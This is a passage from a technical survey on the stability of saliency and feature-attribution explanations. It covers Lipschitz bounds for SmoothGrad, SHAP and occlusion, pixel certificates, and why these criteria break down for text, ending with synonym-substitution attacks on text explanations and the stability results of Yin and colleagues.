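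| Version | Debt 0.20 | Debt 0.48 | Debt 0.51 | Ratio between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 13.3 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.29 | 8.2 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.21 | 1.0 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.1 |

Rounding makes the explanation much more stable, but it also changes the function being explained. At β = 1, an applicant with a debt of 0.20 gets a score of −0.17 for debt, although debts that small don't affect the real model's output. Dombrowski and colleagues find that a β of around 1 works well for their image networks, but the right value depends on the scale of the numbers inside the network.

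In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, lowering β brought the map of a manipulated image closer to the original map. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were also much less successful. SmoothGrad protected the maps about as well, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one. They prove that the two kinds of smoothing are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise has a suitable distribution. For deeper networks, they report only that the maps look similar.

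The theorem does not show that visually similar images receive similar maps. A path along a strongly curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between its ends, so two nearly identical images may be far apart by the theorem's measure of distance. The constant C also comes from products of the layers' weight norms, which can be very large in a deep network.

Training the network differently is another way to reduce curvature. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to increase its error. It made gradient maps more stable under random noise but worsened their relative output stability, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the logits. For plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, this measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12 (lower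 is better). Blurring the network's early internal representations during training reduced it to 11.77.

On this measure, the ordinary network still did better than the blurred one in all six combinations of dataset and explanation method, although Bhusal and colleagues conclude that blurring restores stability. The ordinary network's better score may be partly due to the measure itself, because adversarial training makes the logits respond less to changes in the input, which shrinks the denominator even if the explanation is no less stable. Accuracy also fell on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, from 96.3% for the ordinary network to 66.6% for the adversarially trained network with blurring.

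### A Lipschitz constant for SmoothGrad

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that averaging over noise makes an explanation Lipschitz. (Sushant Agarwal led this paper, and Chirag Agarwal led the one on relative stability measures.) They study SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, in the limit of infinitely many samples:

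SG(x) = E[∇f(a)], where a is drawn from a Gaussian centred on x

They also study C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. It draws its samples from the same Gaussian and fits an ordinary linear regression, without distance weights, a complexity penalty or binning. The two methods have the same expected explanation. The slope of a regression is the covariance between input and output divided by the variance of the input, and Stein's lemma shows that for Gaussian inputs this equals the average gradient.

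Their robustness theorem states that if the length of the gradient never exceeds a constant M, both explanations are Lipschitz with L = M/(2σ). Moving x only shifts the Gaussian. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new Gaussians mostly overlap, so the two averages use nearly the same gradients. The bound holds even if the gradient itself jumps, as it does in a ReLU network.

The theorem's constant is too small, and f(x) = M|x| is a counterexample. Its gradient is −M to the left of zero and M to the right, so the gradient's length is M everywhere except at the corner. The smoothed gradient is M · (2Φ(x/σ) − 1), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. At zero this has slope M · √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8M/σ. With M = 1 and σ = 0.1, the smoothed gradient changes by 0.080 when x moves from 0 to 0.01. The ratio of these changes is 8, while the theorem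 allows at most 5. Rounding the corner slightly would make f differentiable without changing this result much.

The mistake is a factor of two in the proof. Agarwal and colleagues measure the difference between the two Gaussians by the whole area between their curves, but then apply Pinsker's inequality, which limits half that area. The corrected argument gives L = M/σ, which is 10 in the example. The theorem's main conclusions still hold, because the bound is finite, does not depend on the number of features, and shrinks as the noise gets wider.

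For the loan model, the gradient's length is at most 0.72, so the corrected bound on the smoothed gradient's rate of change is 7.2 at σ = 0.1. The actual maximum is 1.6. Without smoothing, the gradient's rate of change has no finite bound.

The theorem covers only the exact average, not the variation between reruns. Agarwal and colleagues found that about 100 samples were enough to bring SmoothGrad and C-LIME close together, but their datasets had at most 15 features. The number of samples their theory requires for C-LIME grows slightly faster than the number of features, which is a serious obstacle for photographs.

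### Astuteness

A single Lipschitz constant has to cover every pair of inputs, including very unusual ones. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, ask instead how often the condition holds. They define explainer astuteness as

A(r, λ) = P( ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r )

where x and x′ are random draws from the data. If 970 of 1,000 close pairs satisfy the inequality, the estimated astuteness is 0.97.

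Similarly, the model is probabilistically Lipschitz if its score changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖ for at least a fraction 1 − α of close pairs. Khan and colleagues use this property to derive a lower bound on astuteness. With Euclidean distances and d features, SHAP has an astuteness of at least 1 − β for λ = 2√d · L, where β ≥ α.

In the proof, each SHAP score is an average of differences between the model's output with the feature and its output without it. When x changes to x′, each output changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖, so the score changes by at most twice that. Combining d such scores into one Euclidean distance gives the factor √d. SHAP also runs the model on inputs with some features set to zero, where the model may be less smooth than on real data, so β can exceed α.

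For occlusion and similar methods, the guarantee of 1 − α requires the model to be smooth on the altered inputs as well as on the data, although Khan and colleagues say it needs no extra assumption. Suppose every applicant has a positive income, and a model gives all of them a score of 0.5. At an income of exactly zero, the model returns 1 for debts below 0.5 and 0 for larger debts. The model is perfectly smooth on the data, so α is zero for any L. But occlusion sets income to zero, so its score for income jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 between applicants with debts just below and just above 0.5.

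Khan and colleagues trained four classifiers on each of seven datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and compared measured astuteness with the lower bound. Measured astuteness was higher than the bound overall in every case, often by a wide margin. Training a network to have a smaller Lipschitz constant also made its explanations more astute. However, the radius r was the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as close, which is much broader than the usual meaning of a small change.

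The bounds also failed to predict which method would be most stable. RISE scores a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave the pixel visible. The λ in its guarantee is half of SHAP's, yet RISE was consistently the least astute of the three methods tested. LIME has no such guarantee if it groups feature values into bins, because two inputs on either side of a bin's edge can receive completely different explanations no matter how smooth the model is.

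High astuteness offers little protection against an attacker. The altered photographs of Ghorbani and colleagues are not random draws from the data, so an explanation method could have an astuteness of 1 and still fail on all of them.

### Bounds for methods that remove features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, return to the worst case. They assume that the model is Lipschitz with one constant L for all inputs, and that its output never exceeds B in absolute value. Their bound covers occlusion, SHAP, RISE and related methods:

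‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

The factor g depends on what replaces a removed feature. It equals L if the replacement is a fixed baseline or a value drawn from the data without regard to the other features. The factor h depends on how the method combines the model's outputs. It is 2√d for SHAP and occlusion and √d for RISE.

The proof writes an attribution as a matrix product A · v, where the vector v lists the model's outputs for all 2^d sets of features and the matrix A is fixed. When x changes to x′, each entry of v changes by at most L · ‖x − x′‖. In each row of A for SHAP or occlusion, the positive entries add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so each score changes by at most 2L · ‖x − x′‖. As in the proof for astuteness, combining the d scores multiplies the bound by √d.

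In the loan model L is 0.72 and d is 2, so the bound for occlusion is 2 × √2 × 0.72, or about 2.0. If an applicant's debt rises from 0.48 to 0.51, the occlusion explanation can change by at most 0.06. With a baseline of zero for both features, it changes from (0.36, 0) to (0.36, −0.004), a difference of 0.004, while the gradient changes by 0.4. The bounds for occlusion and SHAP require only the model's output to be Lipschitz, but a bound for gradient explanations also requires the model's gradient to be Lipschitz, and this condition fails at every kink of a ReLU network.

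The bound is much weaker for images. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so h is 56. Suppose L is 1, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every pixel changes by 0.01. The Euclidean length of the change is then 0.28, and each SHAP score may move by up to 0.56. But the scores add up to a difference between two probabilities, so their average is at most 1/784, or about 0.0013. The bound therefore allows the ranking of pixels by score to change completely. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative, and suggest that bounds for a specific size of change could be tighter.

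Replacing removed features with values that fit the remaining ones makes explanations less stable in the worst case. With this method, g becomes L + 2BM, where M limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features changes with the remaining ones. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99, the paper's formula gives M ≈ 5, so the term 2BM adds about 10 to L if B is 1. It adds nothing if the features are independent.

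The bound also suggests limiting the change by making L smaller. Weight decay encourages this by penalising large weights during training. In experiments on MNIST and on a table of wine measurements, SHAP scores changed less when networks were trained with stronger weight decay.

### Certificates for individual pixels

A bound that covers a whole map can hide the fact that some pixels are stable and others are not. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, give each pixel its own guarantee. Their procedure works with any attribution method:

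1. Choose a percentage K, and mark the top K% of pixels in an explanation as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image and repeat the marking, 100 times in all.
3. Certify a pixel's mark if a statistical test shows that the pixel would receive it in more than a share τ of all noisy copies. Otherwise, give no verdict.

A certified mark then stays the same under any image change with Euclidean length below R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The reasoning resembles the proof for SmoothGrad. A short shift of the Gaussian can change a mark's probability only slightly, so a mark with a clear majority keeps it. The guarantee covers only the majority marks, not the explanation of the original image.

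Anani and colleagues applied the certificate to 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the early attacks targeted. When the methods scored the input pixels directly, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network by fixed rules. Plain gradients and integrated gradients had almost none. RISE did well here despite its low astuteness, but the certificate depends only on which pixels rank highest and not, as astuteness does, on the size of the scores.

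The certified radius R is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacks with ε = 8 can change a 224 by 224 colour photograph by a Euclidean distance of up to about 12, which is 120 times R. But a mark is certified only if it persists under noise with a standard deviation almost five times the per-pixel limit of those attacks. The low rates for gradient methods therefore show mainly that their rankings change under heavy noise.

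A high rate of certified pixels can also be uninformative. If a method returned new random scores every time, then at K = 10 each pixel would count as unimportant in 90% of the copies, and with enough samples the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant. Anani and colleagues found a real case when they applied plain gradients to the last spatial layer of a network. The maps were almost constant grids with high certification rates, but they located the right object no better than chance. Anani and colleagues therefore also measure whether the certified pixels fall on the right object and whether deleting them lowers the model's confidence. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the best overall balance.

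### What the bounds need from the input

The theorems for SmoothGrad, astuteness and feature removal all bound the change in the explanation by a multiple of ‖x − x′‖. They therefore need a norm, which assigns a length to the difference between two inputs, and they are informative only if that length can become small.

In a table of yes/no columns coded as 1 and 0, different rows are at least 1 apart. Any model that outputs a probability from such a table, however erratic, is Lipschitz with L = 1, because its output can never change by more than 1. By the argument of Lin and colleagues, a SHAP score then changes by at most 2 when one answer changes. But SHAP scores for such a model always lie between −1 and 1, so no two can differ by more than 2, and the bound gives no information about the explanation.

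Astuteness has a similar problem. With a radius below 1, the only close pairs are identical rows, and with a larger radius the constant is uninformative again. SmoothGrad has a stronger requirement, that values between yes and no be meaningful, because it evaluates gradients at noisy points such as 0.37. The model usually has a gradient there, but the training data doesn't determine what that gradient should be.

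The certificates for pixels use the same Gaussian noise, but their voting also works with other random changes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies voting to circuits, the parts of a network that handle a particular concept. It guarantees that the selected parts stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find them.

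## Why these criteria do not carry over to text

The stability criteria for tables and images assume that an input can change by a very small amount. Burger, Chen and Le (2023) note in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* that function-based continuity criteria suit those kinds of data, but text is "not so amenable to such direct quantification". An altered text must also keep its grammar and meaning, or it becomes a different document that may need a different explanation. These problems complicate each of the five choices that define a stability criterion.

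### Every explanation of text is continuous

There is no text halfway between "mostly routine" and "largely routine". Let d(x, x′) be any distance under which two different texts are always at least c apart, for some fixed c > 0. The number of changed words or characters is such a distance, with c = 1.

1. The only text closer to x than c is x itself, so the explanation cannot change within that distance, and e is continuous at x.
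2. A model that reads at most 512 tokens from a fixed vocabulary has finitely many possible inputs, so the ratio ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / d(x, x′) takes finitely many values.
3. The largest of these values is a finite L that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for all texts.

The proof assumes only that e gives each text one explanation. Assigning every possible text a fixed list of random scores would therefore also produce "explanations" that are continuous and Lipschitz. Shrinking the neighbourhood does not help, because a neighbourhood with a radius below c contains only x.

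Definitions of faithfulness that rely on small neighbourhoods have the same problem. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, call an attribution locally faithful if a positive score means that the model's output rises when the feature increases slightly and falls when the feature decreases slightly. A feature that records whether a word is present can only be 0 or 1, so it cannot change slightly, and every attribution would count as locally faithful. Potyka and colleagues state their definition for continuous data only.

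The size of L is still useful for guaranteeing a classifier's label. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses it this way. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. If each edit can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 1 and the lead is 2.5, two edits cannot change the label. On AG News, a collection of news articles, the paper's classifier gave a label that was correct and guaranteed against one edit for 38.80% of the texts, and against two edits for 13.93%.

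These guarantees concern the model's output, but the same reasoning would apply to an explanation with a known L. However, L depends on the chosen distance. If swapping one word in the seven-word film line changes the explanation by 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 when the distance is the number of changed words and 3.5 when it is the share of changed words. Neither number means much unless the distance reflects how much the text has changed.

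### Counting words and characters

Here are three altered versions of "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort":

| Replacement | Changed words | Character edits | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "largely" for "mostly" | 1 | 5 | almost none |
| "not" for "mostly" | 1 | 4 | turns the criticism into praise |
| "pleading" for "pleasing" | 1 | 1 | makes the line odd |

All three changes are equally small by word count. The character count is worse because it makes the harmless synonym the largest change. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, raise this objection to string distances in general: words with similar characters can have entirely different meanings. They also show two attacks that each changed one word in the sentence "press the delete key". One replaced "press" with "hit",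 and the other replaced it with "newspaper", probably because its synonym list treated "press" as a noun.

A large number of changed words can be just as misleading. "A mostly routine but intermittently pleasing effort" differs from the original line in five of its seven words but expresses much the same opinion. Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, compare "I am happy" with "I am not unhappy", which is two word edits away. "I am unhappy" is only one edit away from "I am happy".

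Allowing only synonyms solves part of the problem, but words listed as synonyms in a dictionary may not mean the same thing in a particular sentence. When Atmakuri and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, "doing last year's taxes" became "doing endure year's taxes".

The kind of edit can matter more than the amount of text it changes. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), deleting words changed the top-ranked word in 83% of cases for encoder models (the family that includes BERT). Translating the text into another language and back, which can rewrite most of a sentence, changed it in about 3%.

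### Steps that land between words

Token embeddings seem to offer a better distance because they are vectors. *DARE* (2023), a paper on explanations in healthcare, divides a text classifier into a non-differentiable lookup that turns text into embeddings and a differentiable network that turns embeddings into class scores. One could apply the criteria for images to the network alone.

Suppose embeddings had two entries instead of hundreds, and "routine" had these two nearest neighbours:

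| Word | Embedding | Distance from "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| "routine" | (0.40, 0.30) | 0 |
| "exceptional" | (0.64, 0.62) | 0.40 |
| "ordinary" | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.50 |

A step of 0.01 from "routine" leads to (0.41, 0.30), which is not the embedding of any word. No step shorter than 0.40 reaches another word, and the nearest one is the opposite of "routine". Ordinary embeddings can also place a word's opposite nearest to it. Atmakuri and colleagues chose a set that its makers had adjusted to prevent this.

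The network still computes a score and a gradient at (0.41, 0.30), so a search within a radius of 0.1, as in the experiments of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, would return a local Lipschitz estimate. But that estimate would describe inputs that do not correspond to any text. Atmakuri and colleagues give this as the reason attacks designed for images do not transfer directly to text.

Such an estimate is still useful, because an explanation that changes slowly everywhere on the straight line from "routine" to "ordinary" cannot change much between the two words. But an explanation can also vary wildly along the line and still be nearly the same at both words. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that the smallest valid L for a function equals its largest gradient if the set of inputs is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line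 between any two of its members. The set of real texts is not convex, so the largest gradient gives only an upper limit on L, and that limit may be far too high.

Making the neighbourhood larger creates the opposite problem. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider a box in embedding space large enough to allow any replacement at any position. This box contains every sentence of the same length, including, for the film line, "the film deserves every award it won". Earlier methods for guaranteeing labels avoided this by allowing only a few synonyms per word, so they defined the neighbourhood by a list of words instead of a radius.

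Embeddings do not help with insertions and deletions either. Deleting "mostly" from the film line leaves six vectors instead of seven, and one must decide which vectors to pair before subtracting them.

### Comparing lists with different words

Comparing the explanations of two texts raises a similar problem. Burger and colleagues point out that if "ordinary" replaces "routine", the new explanation cannot contain "routine". The explanation maps of two images can be subtracted because every pixel in the first has a counterpart in the second, but comparing text explanations first requires deciding how to match the words.

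Take the LIME scores from the film line, 0.56 for "routine" and −0.14 for "pleasing", with zeros for the other words. Suppose the classifier treats "ordinary" exactly like "routine", so that "ordinary" also gets 0.56. As a second case, suppose someone deletes "an" and no other word's score changes. Three ways of matching the words give these distances:

| Matching rule | "ordinary" for "routine" | "an" deleted |
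|---|---|---|
| By word, with zero for a missing word | 0.79 | 0 |
| By position, with zero for a missing position | 0 | 0.82 |
| Only words that occur in both texts | 0 | 0 |

For comparison, replacing the original explanation with all zeros would be a change of 0.58. Two of the rules give a larger change than that in one of the cases, although the explanation is equivalent in both.

Comparing only the shared words looks best here, and Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) use a version of this method in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*. They replaced one token in each document with newly generated text and compared the scores only on the parts that matched. This reasonably tests whether the rest of the explanation stays the same, but it leaves out the score of the new text. If "ordinary" received 0 instead of 0.56, the distance would still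 be 0, even though the most important word had lost its influence.

Another option is to match each replacement with the word it replaced. This works for one-to-one swaps but not when a phrase replaces a word or the word order changes.

The lists can also differ in length. LIME lists each distinct word once, so replacing a word with another that already occurs in the text leaves one fewer word to score. In an example from a hate-speech dataset, Burger and colleagues' search changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place in the explanation to first. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so the score for "thinking" now covered two places in the tweet.

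*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (Burger and Walter, 2025) shows how much of a measured change in an explanation can come from mismatched words. Burger and Walter made four changes to a short text about dogs, including replacing "love" with "adore" and "helpful" with "useful". Half of the eight words in the new explanation were absent from the old one. "Helpful" scored 0.44 and "useful" scored 0.49, a difference of 0.05. If they are treated as unrelated words and the gaps are filled with zeros, the pair contributes 0.66. Burger and Walter warn that replacing one highly ranked word with a direct synonym can drastically lower the measured similarity, so they do not let their search change the top-ranked words.

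Even when the words match, subtracting scores can hide a change in their ranking. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares explanations based on estimated Shapley values and finds that the mean squared difference between scores is only weakly related to how well the rankings agree (a correlation of −0.41 on Yelp reviews). Rankings agreed less for longer texts, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. This is probably because long texts have many words with scores close to zero, which tiny differences can reorder. If two words with scores of 0.02 and 0.03 swap scores, the ranking changes but the squared differences are only 0.0001 each. Whether a swap matters depends on where in the ranking it happens, since few readers care about the order of two unimportant words.

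### One word may change what the model relies on

With images, a small radius usually keeps the model's output nearly constant, but replacing a single word is a much larger step. Suppose "agreeable" replaces "pleasing" in the film line, and the hypothetical classifier has never learned to treat "agreeable" as praise. The label stays the same, but the probability of a negative label rises from 0.80 to 0.90, as it did when "pleasing" was missing. Removing "routine" now lowers the probability to 0.50 instead of 0.20, so the occlusion score of "routine" falls from 0.60 to 0.40. "Agreeable" scores 0, whereas "pleasing" scored −0.10. The explanation has changed because the classifier behaves differently, so an unchanged explanation would be wrong.

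Potyka and colleagues generalise this point, arguing that neural networks can behave discontinuously when words or pixels are masked. They say a faithful explanation should reflect this if its purpose is to explain what the model does rather than what the user expects it to do. They would demand robust scores only from explanations of a robust model.

They also suggest that unstable gradients have mainly been a problem with discrete data. This understates the problem, because the gradient in the loan model jumps at a debt of 0.5 even though debt is continuous. But their argument about faithfulness does not depend on where instability is most common.

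Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested how often replacing words with synonyms changes the information a model uses. Because the reliability of attribution methods was itself in dispute, they built a two-part model instead of relying on one of those methods. The first part selected about 20% of the words, and the second predicted the label from those words alone, so the prediction could have used only the information in the selected words.

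Ju and colleagues then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label but changed the model's selection of words as much as possible. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences in SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, had an altered version in which the model selected none of the words it had selected in the original. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

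These figures describe the worst cases a search could find, in a model that has to choose a few words and ignore the rest. In a seven-word sentence, 20% is about one word, so a single switch removes all overlap. An ordinary classifier can shift its reliance more gradually. Even so, the experiment shows that the same label and a similar meaning do not guarantee that the model used the same information. As Ju and colleagues note, a two-class model that guessed at random would give the same label half the time.

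One reply is to make the prediction condition stricter. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) requires the score to change by no more than a small amount τ. With τ = 0.05, this would exclude "agreeable", which moves the probability by 0.10.

A stricter limit helps, but a model can reach the same score in different ways. If another altered version also had a probability of 0.80, but removing "routine" lowered it only to 0.70, the word's occlusion score would be 0.10 instead of 0.60. No limit on the change in the full text's score would detect this. Comparing internal representations, as Agarwal and colleagues do for tables, might detect it, but only with access to the model. Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanations on models trained to withstand adversarial changes and excluding low-confidence predictions. Both steps make it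 more likely that a change in the explanation comes from the explanation method, but the results then apply less to ordinary models and uncertain predictions.

### The size of the search

Measuring worst-case stability requires searching for the most damaging change. If a text has 20 words and each has 15 acceptable replacements, there are 1,140 ways to choose three words and 15³ = 3,375 ways to replace them, which gives 3,847,500 variants with exactly three replacements. Checking them all would take about 45 days at one second per explanation. With LIME's default of 5,000 samples per explanation, it would require more than 19 billion runs of the classifier.

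Without a list of candidates, the number is far larger. Ivankay and colleagues call the full search intractable and give its size as |W|^|s|, where |W| is the vocabulary size and |s| is the text length in words. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a 20-word text, this is about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹. They reduce it to |C|^(|s|·ρ), where |C| is the number of candidates per word and ρ is the largest share of words that may change. With 15 candidates and a ρ of 0.15, the formula gives only 3,375, because it leaves out the 1,140 ways of choosing which three words to change. It is therefore correct only if those words are fixed in advance.

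Gradients are less useful here than in the attacks on photographs, because following one leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Published searches instead try replacement words, usually for one word at a time, and keep the best one before moving on. For three chosen words with 15 candidates each, this takes 45 explanations, compared with 3,375 for trying every combination. But it can miss two replacements that change the explanation little separately and a lot together. Burger and Walter therefore also try a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. Even searching one word at a time is slow, and Burger and colleagues needed between three and nine minutes per text on average for two datasets of short texts, with fewer LIME samples than the default.

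Measuring average stability requires no search, but the random changes must leave a usable text. Schoenegger and colleagues found this difficult with their detectors of machine-generated text because random replacement words made the detectors more likely to classify documents as human-written. Finding enough altered versions of machine-written documents that kept their label was therefore impractical, so they used a language model to write the replacements.

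The finite-sample estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola uses only real texts, but a collection of real texts rarely contains close neighbours. The 872 validation sentences of SST-2 form 379,756 pairs, and probably few if any of them differ by a single synonym. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the film line has 69,993 neighbours that differ in one word, and a test set will usually contain none of them. A larger radius would include reviews of other films, but there is no reason to expect those to have the same explanation.

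### Categorical columns

Tables with categorical columns share some of these difficulties. For example, counting changed columns gives a trivial change the same weight as a decisive one. Agarwal and colleagues altered yes/no columns by replacing each value with a random draw that is 1 with probability 0.03 and 0 otherwise. They say this changes only a small fraction of the data, but taken literally, the procedure turns a "yes" into a "no" 97% of the time. Flipping each value with probability 0.03 would match their stated aim.

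Other parts of the problem are also easier for tables. Every row has the same columns, so two explanations always have the same length and can be subtracted column by column. The search for the worst case can also be small. A row with ten yes/no columns has ten neighbours that differ in one answer, and only 1,024 rows are possible, so one can explain every row and find the worst case exactly.

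## Word substitutions that leave the prediction unchanged

The criteria for tables and images are based on a search of a ball around the input for the point with the most different explanation. For text, one can instead list replacements for each word and search the variants they produce. A variant belongs to the neighbourhood if only a few words differ, each new word is a synonym of the old one, and the model's prediction stays the same or nearly so. Each replacement takes the place of exactly one word, so one can compare the variant's explanation with the original's position by position.

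### The first attacks on text explanations

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) required only that the predicted label stay the same. Their search starts with the word whose removal changes the prediction most. It tries replacing that word with up to 50 of its neighbours in word embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart, selects the variant whose explanation differs most from the original, and moves on to the next word.

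They compared explanations by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They counted negative values as 0. For integrated gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, the average correlation on SST-2 was 0.65 when they searched for the worst case by replacing at most 10% of the words. Variants picked at random from the same candidates gave 0.80, so random substitutions were enough to produce more than half of the drop from 1. The figures for LIME were almost the same, 0.64 and 0.79.

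A second version of the search, designed to move the explanation's centre of mass, did little better than chance, at 0.78 for integrated gradients. One reason may be that the centre of mass is calculated by adding up positive and negative scores. In the film line, where the LIME scores are 0.56 for "routine" and −0.14 for "pleasing", the centre falls on "effort", a word with a score of zero.

TextExplanationFooler, which Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, also requires only that the predicted label stay the same. It first masks each word in turn to see which one affects the explanation most, and then tries 15 synonyms per word. On five datasets and six types of network, it lowered the correlation between the original and new scores more than random replacements did. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word. The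 attack was nearly as effective when it visited words in random order but still picked the synonym that changed the explanation most. When it ranked the words but chose synonyms at random, it was only slightly better than a fully random attack.

Atmakuri and colleagues tested integrated gradients on RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, using the validation sentences of SST-2. They kept the label fixed and measured the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. They report that misspellings caused large shifts in up to 86% of the samples, synonyms in 67.1%, other inflections of the same word in 39.5%, and deletions in 32.1%. These rates do not show that misspellings are more damaging in themselves, because the misspelling attack changed the highest-scoring word, while the deletion attack removed the lowest-scoring words.

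### Limiting the change in the score

Yin and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a limit on the model's score. Let m(x) be the ranking of the words by importance, and s(x) the probability of the label that the model gave the original text. Their stability criterion is then

Stab(x) = min Spearman(m(x), m(x̃)), over all x̃ with |s(x) − s(x̃)| ≤ τ and at most k words replaced by synonyms

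Yin and colleagues set k to 4, and τ to 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for an older kind of network. They approximate the minimum with a greedy search:

1. Take the most important word in the original ranking.
2. Try each of its synonyms, and compute the new explanation.
3. Keep the synonym that changes the ranking most.
4. Repeat with the next most important word, until the score has moved by more than τ or k words are new.

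For a text of n words with no ties in the ranking, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where dᵢ is the number of places word i has moved in the ranking. For five words, this is 1 − Σdᵢ²/20.

Suppose a classifier gives "a slow but lovely film" a 0.80 probability of being positive, and an explanation method ranks its words in the order "lovely", "slow", "film", "but", "a". Let k be 2 and τ be 0.1. The search first replaces "lovely", and then, with the best replacement in place, "slow":

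| Replacement | Score | New ranking | Spearman | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "charming" for "lovely" | 0.78 | slow, charming, film, but, a | 0.90 | allowed |
| "beautiful" for "lovely" | 0.84 | film, beautiful, slow, but, a | 0.70 | kept |
| "pleasant" for "lovely" | 0.65 | but, film, slow, pleasant, a | 0.00 | score moved too far |
| "sluggish" for "slow" | 0.74 | sluggish, film, beautiful, but, a | 0.70 | allowed |
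| "unhurried" for "slow" | 0.88 | film, but, beautiful, unhurried, a | 0.20 | kept |

In the last row, four words have moved two places each, so the correlation, which is the explanation's stability, is 1 − 16/20 = 0.20. If only the label had to stay the same, the search would have chosen "pleasant" and reached 0.00 after one replacement. The true minimum may be lower than 0.20, because the search never tests "charming" together with "unhurried".

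### What Yin and colleagues found

Yin and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 model, and a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word in both directions. The datasets were SST-2, Yelp reviews and a version of AG News reduced to two topics. They explained the models' predictions on 200 test texts from each dataset, half from each class, and averaged the results over three training runs.

They also proposed an explanation method, VaPGD. It starts from the text's token embeddings and moves them in 50 small steps that lower the model's score, keeping them within a fixed radius. A word's importance is how far its embedding moves. With a single step, this gives the same ranking as the vanilla gradient, which scores each word by the length of its gradient.

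The table shows the results for BERT, along with a second test called comprehensiveness. This is the average fall in the score after replacing the most important 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the words with a blank token. Higher is better in both tests.

| Method | Stability: SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | Comprehensiveness: SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPGD | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.373 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
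| Vanilla gradient | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.371 | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.284 |
| Occlusion | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.498 | 0.480 | 0.233 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.562 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| Gradient × input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.081 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.039 |

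VaPGD is the most stable method, but its lead over the vanilla gradient is small. LIME scores best for comprehensiveness on all three datasets, although its stability on Yelp is practically zero. With the BiLSTM, the vanilla gradient is also near the top for stability and LIME near the bottom, but LIME leads on comprehensiveness only on SST-2.

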